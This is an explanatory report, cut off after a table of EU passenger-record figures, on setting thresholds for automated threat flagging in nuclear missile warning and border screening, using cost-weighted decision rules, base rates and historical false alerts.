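# Handling uncertainty in automated threat flagging when false alarms can escalate

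## Threat flags, false alarms and the ways they escalate

Automated threat flagging uses machines to pick out the few that may be dangerous from a large stream of objects, events or people. For example, a satellite's processor might pick out a flare of heat that could be a missile, or a border agency's software might pick out a passenger who could be travelling on somebody else's papers. Each output is a threat flag, which means only that the case may be a threat. People or other machines still have to work out whether it is one and what to do about it. The operator is the body that runs the system and decides what it should flag. An AI analyst is an AI system that assesses evidence of a threat and reports on it to people who may act.

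Most of the threats these systems look for have a very low base rate, which is the share of all the cases examined where the threat is real. For some threats, it has so far been zero. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at North America, so every warning of such an attack has been false. A false warning can still do great harm by setting off an armed response or putting an innocent person through repeated searches and detentions. Operators keep the systems running because missing a real attack could be far worse.

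### Four outcomes and one trade-off

Any case that passes through a flagging system ends in one of four ways.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the case | True alarm | False alarm (false positive) |
| The system does not flag it | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence |

False alarms tend to come to light because someone investigates and finds nothing. Misses often stay hidden because, at the time, the people watching the screens see no flag, just as they would if there were no threat.

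Many detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system raises a flag. Real threats tend to score higher than harmless things, but the two ranges overlap. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a coastal radar scores 1,000 echoes in a night, 10 from hostile aircraft and 990 from seagulls. With the threshold at 70 out of 100, the system flags 7 aircraft and 20 gulls, so there are 3 misses and 20 false alarms. To reduce the misses, the operator lowers the threshold to 50, and the system now flags 9 aircraft and 120 gulls. The radar distinguishes aircraft from gulls no better or worse than before, but there are 2 fewer misses and 100 more false alarms, and the share of flags that are true has dropped from about a quarter to 7%.

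The gull example comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) accepts that more money and ingenuity can reduce both errors together. But for a given outlay, guarding harder against one error means guarding less against the other. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, treated the conflict between sure detection and few false warnings as common knowledge among designers.

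### From sensor to action

In September 2011, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction describing how a missile warning travels. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy under the US Freedom of Information Act in November 2018. In July 2026, the institute's director, Peter Hayes, published a close reading of it, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). He cautions that a later text may have superseded the instruction and that much of the equipment has probably changed, but he thinks the main design still holds.

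The instruction divides warning into three stages. Detection means spotting an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means analysing events to separate those that threaten the United States and its interests from all others. Notification means sending the results to command centres by computer link or voice. At each stage, how well the process works is related to how many anomalous reports it produces. Operators can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". This seems to conflict with the instruction's repeated requirement that warning be "unambiguous", which Hayes considers misleading and possibly delusional.

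A false alarm can start at detection, discrimination or notification. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists four occasions in 1979 and 1980 when a warning went up to senior commanders. Three of them fit this scheme rather well. In October 1979 a radar registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile, which was an error of detection. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for troop training, and one of them produced an unusual projection of the area under threat. The sensors had correctly detected the launches, and the difficulty was in discrimination. In June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, put the digit 2 into outgoing messages where there should have been zeros. No sensor had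 detected anything, so the fault was in notification. The fourth case, in November 1979, began when simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer system by mistake. It fits none of the three stages, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the scheme.

The instruction also gives a real example of the same infrared satellites serving two kinds of warning with different tolerances for error. Strategic warning, which concerns attacks on North America, has "little room for error". Theatre warning protects forces in a region such as the Middle East, where missiles may land within minutes, so commanders prefer the fastest possible report and accept that more of the reports will be false. Besides adjusting the threshold, operators can wait for another look, which can reduce both false alarms and missed threats, but the people under the missile may not have enough time.

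### Who flags, and what happens next

In missile and air warning, the operator is a military command. According to the U.S. Space Force (2022), its Space Warning units operate nearly all American missile-warning sensors, and NORAD judges whether the detections threaten North America. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert automatically when the data pass preset thresholds and at least two independent sensor systems agree. Officers at command centres then check the alert again. In 1980, as Hart and Goldwater describe it, officers did this checking through telephone conferences of rising seniority. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile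 attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have been threats. There were four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The time available for these checks depends on the weapon. Turner put the longest possible notice at several hours for bombers and several minutes for missiles from submarines.

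Intelligence analysis is slower and vaguer. The operator is an intelligence agency or a military staff, and a flag usually concerns an intention, a shipment or a developing crisis. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses the term "intelligence warning" for threats as varied as an attack on an ally, the collapse of a state and an economic development that might disrupt its plans. Whoever raises the flag seldom acts on it. An analyst writes an assessment, and commanders and officials read it and decide whether to send a ship or ask for more evidence. They often have only the written report to go on. In 2026, a flawed report prepared with the help of AI led American forces to get ready to intercept a Chinese vessel, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

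Border screening flags private people rather than rival states. A border, customs or immigration agency runs software that compares booking records, travel documents and sometimes faces with watchlists, and applies rules to find patterns the agency considers suspicious, often before the traveller has boarded. A flag may lead only to a few extra questions, or it may lead to a search, a missed flight, refusal of entry or detention. It may also leave a record that makes another flag more likely on the next trip. The traveller may never learn what caused the flag, and so has little chance of correcting a mistake.

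### Three routes from a false alarm to harm

False alarms escalate most simply when people believe the flag and act on it. Suppose a chemist is flying home from a conference, and the software flags her because her name and birth date match those of a suspect's associate. Officers hold her overnight, copy her phone and pass the record to two other governments. At the next border the flag is stronger because she now has a history of detention.

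Each step in that story was an officer's decision, not an automatic result of the step before. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, made the same point about nuclear accidents: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He concluded that preventing accidents is only part of the remedy, and that governments also have to constrain the decisions accidents can trigger. Likewise, the harm from false alarms in a flagging system depends both on how often they occur and on what the rules allow people to do in response.

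A false alarm can also cause harm through the other side's reaction, even when nobody means to attack. Suppose country A's radar reports missiles that do not exist, and A sends its bombers into the air so they won't be destroyed on the ground. Country B sees the bombers but doesn't know about the radar fault, so it puts its own missiles on alert. That alert looks like confirmation to A's officers, who are still trying to work out whether their radar is right.

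Schelling (1958) named the fear behind this kind of escalation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where he asked whether two rational players could become victims of their own expectations about each other. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

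Schelling found that fear between two rational rivals leads to attack suddenly, once it passes a threshold, rather than building up by degrees. Suppose peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering one −*h*, and simultaneous attack 0, and that both sides know the chance *P* that the rival attacks without good reason. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h* on average and holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, so holding back is better whenever *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, a 20% chance that the rival attacks irrationally is no reason to strike first. Once the chance passes 50%, striking first is the better choice, the rival knows it, and both attack.

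With an imperfect warning system, the spiral returns. A government that grows more afraid of attack lowers its warning threshold to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. The rival notices the greater danger and lowers its own threshold. Each side's chance of attacking by mistake now rises with the other's, although neither has chosen war. Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react. For example, if each matches half of any increase in the other's chance of a mistaken attack, an initial rise of 3 percentage points on one side ends up as 4 points there and 2 on the other. If each matches the whole increase, the process never settles. Schelling showed that, in the symmetrical version of his model and with peace worth more than victory, two rivals limited to identical warning systems would do best to have none. He did not expect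 them to agree on this easily. A threshold is partly an instruction about how long to wait and how sure to be, which an outsider cannot inspect.

All of this depends on a large advantage in striking first. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for better evidence, and its rival, knowing this, can be calmer too. The premise was plausible when Schelling wrote. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes American commanders in the mid-1950s who assumed that warning of a coming Soviet attack would call for a quick pre-emptive launch of bombers, and the first unified US nuclear war plan, of 1960, included pre-emptive options. False data also led US bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines on both 3 and 6 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater call this prudent, since the bombers would have had only minutes to escape, but they don't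 discuss how it might have looked from Moscow, and they mention no Soviet counter-alert. The case for taking this route seriously therefore rests more on the model and the war plans than on a complete historical example. In Schelling's account, when both sides in a crisis have gone on extraordinary alert, the alert may deter an attack for as long as both keep it up, but false alarms may also become more frequent and easier to believe, and a side that relaxes too early gives the other a good opportunity to attack.

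The remaining way false alarms can escalate is through inattention. Suppose a port's underwater sensors report a diver forty times in a month, and each time the guard finds a seal. At the forty-first alarm he finishes his tea before going to look, and this time it is a diver. Alert fatigue is the usual term for responses that become slower or weaker, or stop, after many alerts that did not matter. The guard's delay is understandable after forty false alarms. Ordering him to run every time may cure the fatigue, but if he runs with his weapon drawn, he is more dangerous to the next swimmer.

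A false alarm can also weaken the response to a real attack on the same night. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts in June 1980 after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy could produce such a burst on purpose. Turner lists spoofing, which means generating false signatures that a warning system mistakes for threatening events, among the ways to destroy a system's credibility. He adds that such deliberate interference can itself count as a sign that an attack is coming.

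## Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. An operator who acts on anything with at least a 1% chance of being a threat is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realizing it. The operator can instead estimate how much harm each error would do, then calculate the threshold from those estimates. The calculation is short, but some of the results are surprising when a false alarm can start a conflict.

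### The rule

Suppose an officer has to decide whether to act on a flag, and after looking at all the evidence she puts the probability of a real threat at *q*. Acting when there is no threat costs C_FP (FP for false positive). Failing to act when there is one costs C_FN (FN for false negative), which is the loss that acting would have prevented. Her expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP if she acts and *q* × C_FN if she holds back. So she should act when

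*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

C_FN is easy to overstate. A missile heading for an air base and the city beside it threatens enormous harm, but if the decision is whether to get the bombers off the runway, C_FN is only the value of saving the bombers, because the city suffers either way.

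Sensors supply evidence rather than *q* itself, and how far the evidence should move the officer depends on how common the threat was to begin with. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable it is if the threat is real than if it is not. With a base rate of *p*, the odds of a threat before any evidence are *p*/(1 − *p*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. The same threshold then becomes

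likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Flagging a rare threat requires strong evidence. If a false alarm and a missed threat are equally harmful, and one case in 10,000 is a real threat, a flag is justified only when the evidence is at least 9,999 times as probable under a real threat as under a harmless cause.

The likelihood-ratio form is a standard result of signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar around the 1950s and psychologists then applied to human observers. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow added the option for a classifier to decline to decide and pass the case on, with a penalty for doing so. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) uses Chow's rule to set the point at which a specialised system should hand a task to somebody else, and concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". A system is badly built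 if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

Qian adds that as the stakes rise, the detector has to flag threats on weaker evidence. That is right for the case in the paper, where a false alarm only means paying a modest fee for unnecessary help. It doesn't carry over to missile warning, where higher stakes can make false alarms more harmful as well as missed threats.

### When the false alarm can start a conflict

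To allow for escalation, write the cost of a false alarm as

C_FP = *c* + *rL*

Here *c* is the direct cost, such as fuel and lost sleep, *r* is the chance that the response provokes a conflict that would not otherwise have happened, and *L* is the loss from that conflict.

For example, a commander might have to decide whether to disperse bombers. With invented numbers, the direct cost of a false alarm is 1, a miss costs 1,000, and a conflict would cost 10,000. If the commander ignores escalation, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the bombers should leave on almost any hint of an attack. But if there is a 1% chance that the rival sees the bombers move and reacts in a way that leads to war, that risk adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the cost of a false alarm. C_FP becomes 101, and the threshold rises to 101/1,101, or about 9%. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio needed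 rises from 10 to about 1,010.

In this example, the escalation term exceeds the direct cost once *r* passes 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, but an operator who leaves the term out because it is too uncertain is making a strong assumption that it is close to zero. The same calculation applies to an innocent traveller whose detention becomes a reason to detain her again, with *r* as the chance that one stop sets off a chain of further measures and *L* as the harm the whole chain does to her.

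A miss can also cause escalation. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* examines weapons that might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton argues that mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one could increase escalation risks before launch, though not after, and that the uncertainty may last much longer before launch. For example, a commander might bomb a missile unit believing it is conventional, and the owner would see an attack on its nuclear forces. C_FN then needs its own escalation term. If the chance of provoking a conflict this way is 10% and the loss from that conflict is again 10,000, C_FN doubles to 2,000 and the threshold in the bomber example falls from 9% to about 5%.

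In practice, leaders may not make this comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), which published Acton's study, warns that when analysts cannot tell how a missile is armed, leaders may assume it carries a nuclear warhead, for military and psychological reasons. That amounts to a threshold near zero, which makes sense only if a false alarm about a nuclear warhead would do almost no harm.

### The evidence needed in a crisis

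An attack is more likely in a crisis, but under the formula this justifies accepting weaker evidence of one only if nothing else changes. Suppose tension with the rival raises the base rate tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Because the rival's forces are also nervous, the chance that dispersing the bombers provokes a war rises from 1% to 10%.

| | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
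| Chance that the response provokes a conflict | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 101 | 1,001 |
| Cost of a miss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability needed to act | 9% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | about 1,010 | about 1,000 |

The two changes cancel, so a sensor reading that was too weak to justify dispersal last month is still too weak. An officer who accounts for the higher base rate but not the rival's nervousness would act at a likelihood ratio of about 101, a tenth of the correct threshold.

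The exact cancellation depends on the numbers chosen, and with other numbers the required evidence could rise or fall. If the crisis also doubles the cost of a miss, perhaps because more aircraft are sitting on the runway, the evidence needed falls by half. Because *r* cannot exceed 1, the cost of a false alarm in the example can grow at most about 99 times, so weaker evidence is enough if the base rate rises a thousandfold. *r* may even fall when war is coming anyway, since a false alarm cannot provoke a conflict that was already certain. The required evidence falls only when the odds of an attack have grown by a larger factor than the ratio of C_FP to C_FN has, and a commander who wants to lower a threshold in a crisis should be able to explain why they have.

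### Why each action needs its own threshold

Different responses need different flagging thresholds, because the harm they can cause differs by several orders of magnitude. These harm values are invented and use the same scale as before. Firing on a false alarm is certain to start the conflict.

| Action | Cost if there is no threat | Loss prevented if the threat is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
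| Look again with another sensor | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Warn commanders | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Disperse the bombers | 101 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Fire | 10,001 | 1,000 | 91% |

If the operator used a single threshold, setting it low enough for a second look would send bombers into the air several times a day, and setting it high enough for firing would mean that nobody looked at anything. The 91% threshold for firing is also too low for anyone who thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is much more than ten times as bad as losing some weapons on the ground. With *L* at 1,000,000, the firing threshold rises to 99.9%.

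The low threshold for a second look agrees with a rule of thumb in computer security. Roytman (2018), in *For Good Measure*, argues that when events are rare and there are two rounds of testing, the first test must produce as few false negatives as possible. A later test can rule out a false alarm, but it is never run on a threat that the first test missed.

Chow's option of declining to decide also shows when to stop looking. Suppose a second look has a cost of *d* and would settle the matter while there is still time to disperse the bombers. It beats dispersing at once when *d* is less than (1 − *q*) × 101, and it beats doing nothing when *d* is less than *q* × 1,000. At a cost of 0.1, looking again is the best choice at any probability between 0.01% and 99.9%. The cost of waiting rises as time runs out. At 5, the range shrinks to between 0.5% and 95%, and above about 92 the commander should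 not wait at any probability. If the second look might not settle the matter, the range is narrower still.

The American system of telephone conferences resembles this ladder. According to Hayes, routine conferences more than doubled and conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold as the Cold War worsened again in the 1980s, yet only six events led to a threat assessment conference. The growth in the lower tiers could reflect more launches or officers becoming more willing to call a meeting. Either way, the extra activity seldom reached the tier with more dangerous responses.

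### Theatre and strategic warning

SI 534-16, the American instruction on missile warning, puts speed ahead of certainty in theatre warning, a strategy it calls "assured" warning. This is close to what the formula would give, though the instruction doesn't contain the formula. According to Hayes, the centre that verifies theatre reports is supposed to give users a worst-case account and identify anything it knows to be false.

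Both parts of the formula lower the threshold for theatre warning. Such warning mainly supports passive defence, such as getting people under cover, so a false report does little harm, while a missed missile may kill them. The base rate is also much higher than for an attack on North America. Hayes writes that in recent wars the two sides may fire hundreds of missiles in a day. Suppose one in ten of the heat flares that a satellite picks up over a war zone is a missile heading for troops, and that a needless run to the shelter does a hundredth as much harm as a missed missile. The likelihood ratio required is then 0.01 × 9, or 0.09. Because this is below 1, the siren should sound even when the remaining evidence points moderately against an attack.

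Strategic warning supports decisions about the survival and use of nuclear forces. In this setting, *rL* is very large and the base rate is too low to measure, so the most dangerous responses should have a very high threshold, even if no sensor can make the warning unambiguous.

The two are hard to keep apart. The theatre system is formally separate from the strategic one, but they share satellites and some ground equipment. The instruction also covers "event mistyping", in which an operator reports a theatre missile under the class that concerns strategic warning, or the reverse, and it says correct typing is critical because the type prompts certain actions. A report that met only a low threshold could then reach people who assume it met a high one. Theatre commands also send warnings directly into their own forces' data links. Hayes worries that an error in a regional conflict could now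 spread through a centralised system within minutes. If so, *r* for a theatre alarm is larger than the disruption of a trip to the shelter suggests, and the argument for tolerating false reports depends on where they go.

### China and the fear of a miss

The costs also differ between countries, even when their sensors are the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states evaluate the risks of using AI in this field within their broader nuclear posture. A country with missile submarines safely at sea loses little by waiting to confirm a suspected attack, but one that could lose most of its weapons in a surprise strike might no longer be able to retaliate if it waits. In the table above, the threshold for firing rises from 91% to 99.9% when the loss that firing would prevent falls from 1,000 to 10.

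China had a small nuclear force for decades and has long doubted that it would survive a first strike, so the formula predicts a strong fear of misses there. The best-known evidence comes from Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, who reviewed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reports that the Chinese writers were mainly concerned with solving false negatives, in contrast with American military analysts. Kania (2024), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, lists the review under the title "Fear of False Negatives" as part of the groundwork for later research on China's command systems.

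A few months after the review came out, Gady (2018) interviewed Saalman about this fear in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*. She described a long-standing worry that a new technology or a precision strike could catch China off guard, and linked it to uncertainty about whether its forces would survive. But she said Chinese military planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, especially one that begins with false information entering their systems.

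The review is good evidence of what Chinese engineers were writing about up to 2018, but weaker evidence of the thresholds Chinese officers use, which are secret. Sensor designers have reasons to write about missed targets that have nothing to do with nuclear doctrine. Richter and Tom also cite Chinese technical work from 2019 to 2021 on reducing false alarms, and a 2021 article in the army's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. They think China prefers technical fixes for false alarms to political or regulatory safeguards that would slow its response, but they say this is hard to judge with high confidence.

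Opinion in China has also become more varied, or at least more visible. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that Chinese experts now raise concerns that AI could intensify escalation and lead to nuclear misuse. An academic at Dalian Maritime University was more hopeful, arguing in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University gave the example of a country that hardens its missile silos so that it can still retaliate after an attack. Hardening does not change the sensors, but it lowers C_FN, and a government that feels safer can demand better evidence.

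### Are the costs just guesses?

Nobody knows how many times worse a nuclear war would be than a missed flight, and estimates of *r* are hardly more reliable. A formula that relies on these numbers may not improve on an experienced officer's judgement.

The rule needs only the ratio of the two costs, and any threshold already implies a ratio. We can also vary the guesses to see how the result changes. This table keeps *c* at 1 and *L* at 10,000, and varies the other two numbers in the bomber example by a factor of ten in each direction.

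| Chance that the response provokes a conflict | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The thresholds run from 0.1% to 91%, so the objection has real force, and it is a mistake to present 9% as the scientifically correct one. But some decisions are the same at every threshold in the table. The bombers should stay where they are if the probability of attack is 0.01%, and go if it is 95%. Between those extremes, the table shows which disagreement matters. If the evidence puts the chance of attack at 3% and a miss costs 1,000, the decision depends on whether *r* is nearer 0.1% or 1%, and people who study the rival's past reactions may be able to help estimate that. When no estimate can settle the matter, it is usually better to look for an action that does less harm if the alarm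 is false, such as readying the crews without taking off, than to keep arguing over the numbers.

The base rate is also uncertain, and past data are of little use in estimating it for an attack that has never happened. Lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the likelihood ratio needed in the original example from about 1,010 to about 101,000. An operator should publish the range along with the threshold, because a single figure would hide this hundredfold difference.

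### Who pays for each error

Adding up costs can hide who bears them. When a border agency stops an innocent traveller, she loses her flight and perhaps the job she was travelling for, while the agency loses an hour of an officer's time. Suppose the stop costs the agency 5 and the traveller 200, and a miss costs the public 10,000. If the agency counts only its own cost from stopping an innocent traveller, it will stop anyone with at least a 0.05% probability of being a threat. If it also counts the traveller's cost, the threshold is 2%, forty times as high.

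Counting everyone's costs, including those of people abroad who have no vote, would partly answer the objection. Compensating wrongly stopped travellers would also help, because it moves some of the cost onto the agency's own budget. But the formula gives the same total whether one traveller is stopped a hundred times or a hundred travellers are stopped once each, and most people would think the first much worse. A limit on how often a person can be stopped on the same evidence therefore has to be set separately.

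Blame distorts the threshold in a similar way. Jha (2015), a physician, writes in the title of an opinion piece that patients with false positives thank their doctors and patients with false negatives sue them. The American rules for theatre missile warning also treat a missed event more severely than a false report. USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) counts both as reporting errors, but a unit that sends a false report cancels it and tells the other commands, while a missed event "constitutes mission failure". The 2011 instruction kept that language.

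This attitude is defensible for theatre warning, because a miss there is much worse than a false alarm. It becomes a problem when officials apply it to responses that could provoke a war. If an officer expects a miss to damage her career a hundred times as much as a false alarm would, her private threshold is about 1%, even where fairly weighing the harm to everyone would put it at 9%.

Blame is probably not the whole explanation. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and "especially prone to false positives". They had strong incentives to be accurate, and Friedman reports that their biases are also widespread among the general public, who face no inquiry after an intelligence failure. So a fairer system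 of blame might leave much of the bias in place. Training looks promising, since two minutes of it significantly improved performance.

It still helps to have senior officials, rather than the person on shift, judge how bad each error would be. If they agree on the threshold in advance and sign it, an officer who follows it has a defence however the case turns out. It also helps to separate the estimate from the decision. When an AI analyst reports a 3% chance of attack, the people accountable for the decision can weigh the errors themselves. If it reports only "threat", someone's judgement of how bad each error would be is already built in, and readers cannot tell whose.

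### Who may change a threshold in a crisis

Under the American instruction, an office in Strategic Command strictly controls most changes to the warning system's design and procedures, partly through formal review boards. The exception is a safeguard against accidental missile reports at theatre warning sites. In peacetime, an operator there must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action at his own discretion. USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive already allowed this.

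This changes the protection against slips but not the evidence required. It saves little time on one report, though the savings could add up during a heavy raid. But the protection disappears when officers are most tired and people are most likely to believe a mistaken report. That may be reasonable for warnings that only send people to shelters, but it would be much harder to defend for a report that could reach people who control nuclear weapons.

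Whoever sets a threshold should be accountable for both errors. A site commander knows better than anyone what a miss would do to his own troops, so he can decide how readily to sound the siren. He cannot easily judge how a rival government will react to bombers leaving their base. If he ignores that reaction, he will use the 0.1% threshold from the earlier example instead of 9%. The national command and the political leaders above it should therefore keep control of thresholds for actions that the rival can see. Pressure for speed also comes from people other than local commanders. Richter and Tom mention a research director in China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, who won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control.

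The main argument against central control is that the centre may be slow, or may be the first thing an enemy destroys. Preparation can answer much of this objection. In peacetime, leaders can approve a few threshold settings, each with written cost assumptions and conditions for use, and let local commanders switch between them for protective actions. A site that loses contact with headquarters should keep its power to warn and shelter people, but gain no new power to take provocative action. Every change of setting should go into a log, reach the other commands at once, and expire after a fixed number of hours unless a senior officer renews it. Border agencies need expiry times just as much, because few people will be willing to take responsibility for raising a threshold that was lowered after an attack.

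## Estimating how many flags will be false in border screening

Before an agency switches on a screening system, it can estimate what share of the flags will be true. It needs to know the share of travellers who are dangerous (the base rate), the share of dangerous travellers the system will catch, and the share of harmless travellers it will flag by mistake. From these it can calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are true. When threats are rare, the PPV is usually far lower than people expect from a system that is right 99% of the time.

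### A forecast for a million travellers

Suppose a million people fly into a country and 100 of them are dangerous. The system catches 99% of the dangerous travellers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 99 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of flags are true. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of threats caught and *f* for the share of harmless travellers flagged, the formula is

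PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The 1% error rate has a large effect on the PPV because it applies to almost every traveller. Catching all 100 dangerous travellers would add only one true flag and leave the PPV at about 1%, whereas cutting *f* to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% of these travellers correctly.

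If an officer then reviews every flag, clearing 95% of the false ones and mistakenly clearing 10% of the true ones, about 500 harmless travellers and 89 dangerous ones remain flagged. The PPV rises to about 15%, but she lets 10 dangerous people go, in addition to the one the software missed. To raise the PPV to 50% without clearing any more true flags, she would have to clear about 99.1% of the false ones. Even 95% may be optimistic if she only rereads the booking record that led to the false flag.

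Of the three inputs, *f* is the easiest to measure. The agency can run the software on real bookings without acting on the results. Nearly all the travellers are harmless, so the share flagged will almost equal *f*. The catch rate is harder to estimate because there are few known cases, and the people an agency has caught may differ from those who got through. Estimates of the base rate are often little better than guesses, so the forecast should cover a range.

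| Dangerous travellers per million | True flags | False flags | PPV | PPV after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 64% |

An agency that doesn't know the catch rate can still calculate an upper limit on the PPV, which is the base rate divided by the share of travellers flagged. If 1 traveller in 10,000 is dangerous and the system flags 1 in 100, at most 1% of flags can be true, even if the system catches every dangerous traveller.

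### Coincidences across many indicators

Requiring several suspicious signs at once reduces false flags well if the agency names the signs in advance, but much less well if any combination will do. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system with 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15, about 7 × 10³² different sets qualify. An innocent person matches five indicators on average, and about 0.02% of innocent people match at least 15, which makes 226 false flags in a city of a million.

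False flags increase much faster than the number of indicators. In the same model, going from 1,000 indicators to 1,200 raises false flags from 226 to about 1,400, and going to 2,000 raises them to about 83,000. The agency could cut that to about 120 by requiring 24 matches instead of 15, but then it would miss a dangerous traveller who matches 18.

With the original 1,000 indicators, requiring 20 matches instead of 15 cuts the false flags from 226 per million to fewer than one. Whether the system is still useful at that threshold depends on how many indicators real threats match, and Pollanen doesn't analyse the detection of real threats. The model therefore can't support Pollanen's conclusion that beyond a critical scale neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. An indicator that dangerous travellers match far more often than other travellers do is worth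 adding, provided the system weights it by its likelihood ratio instead of just counting matches.

The calculation also assumes that matches are independent, which they aren't in real bookings. A seasonal worker who books late, pays cash and carries little luggage matches three indicators for one innocent reason. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 indicators come in 200 bundles of five that always match together. The average is still five matches per person, but anyone who matches three bundles reaches 15, and about 80,000 innocent people in a million would do so.

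Pollanen also assumes that travellers are independent of each other, and argues that shared events such as large gatherings would only increase the chance of a false alert. That is right if the event makes each person more likely to match. If each person's chance stays the same, the average number of false flags does too, but the flags arrive in bursts, which may be harder for a review office to handle than a steady flow.

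The baseline model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to match each indicator. If one traveller's work or family ties make her twice as likely as her neighbour to match each one, her chance of being flagged is about 8% and his is 0.02%. A system that watches one group somewhat more closely than another can therefore flag that group far more often.

These figures are hypothetical, and a border agency is more likely to write specific rules than to count any 15 matches. But false flags from separate rules also add up. If each of 200 rules wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless travellers, together they can flag up to 2% of harmless travellers.

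### EU passenger name records

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, including the itinerary, payment details, luggage and travel agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send these files to a national Passenger Information Unit for flights into and out of the EU. Its purpose is to fight terrorism and serious crime. Member states had until May 2018 to put it into effect, according to Kuşkonmaz's *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (2026).

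In a review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) explains that the files arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software compares them with police databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has set in advance. For example, a rule may pick out passengers who use a travel agency popular with traffickers, take a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or carry luggage that doesn't suit the length of their stay. Some countries test their rules on historical data first. An officer reviews each match and either discards it or sends it to the police, customs or another authority.

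| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags rejected on review | about 84% | about 81% |

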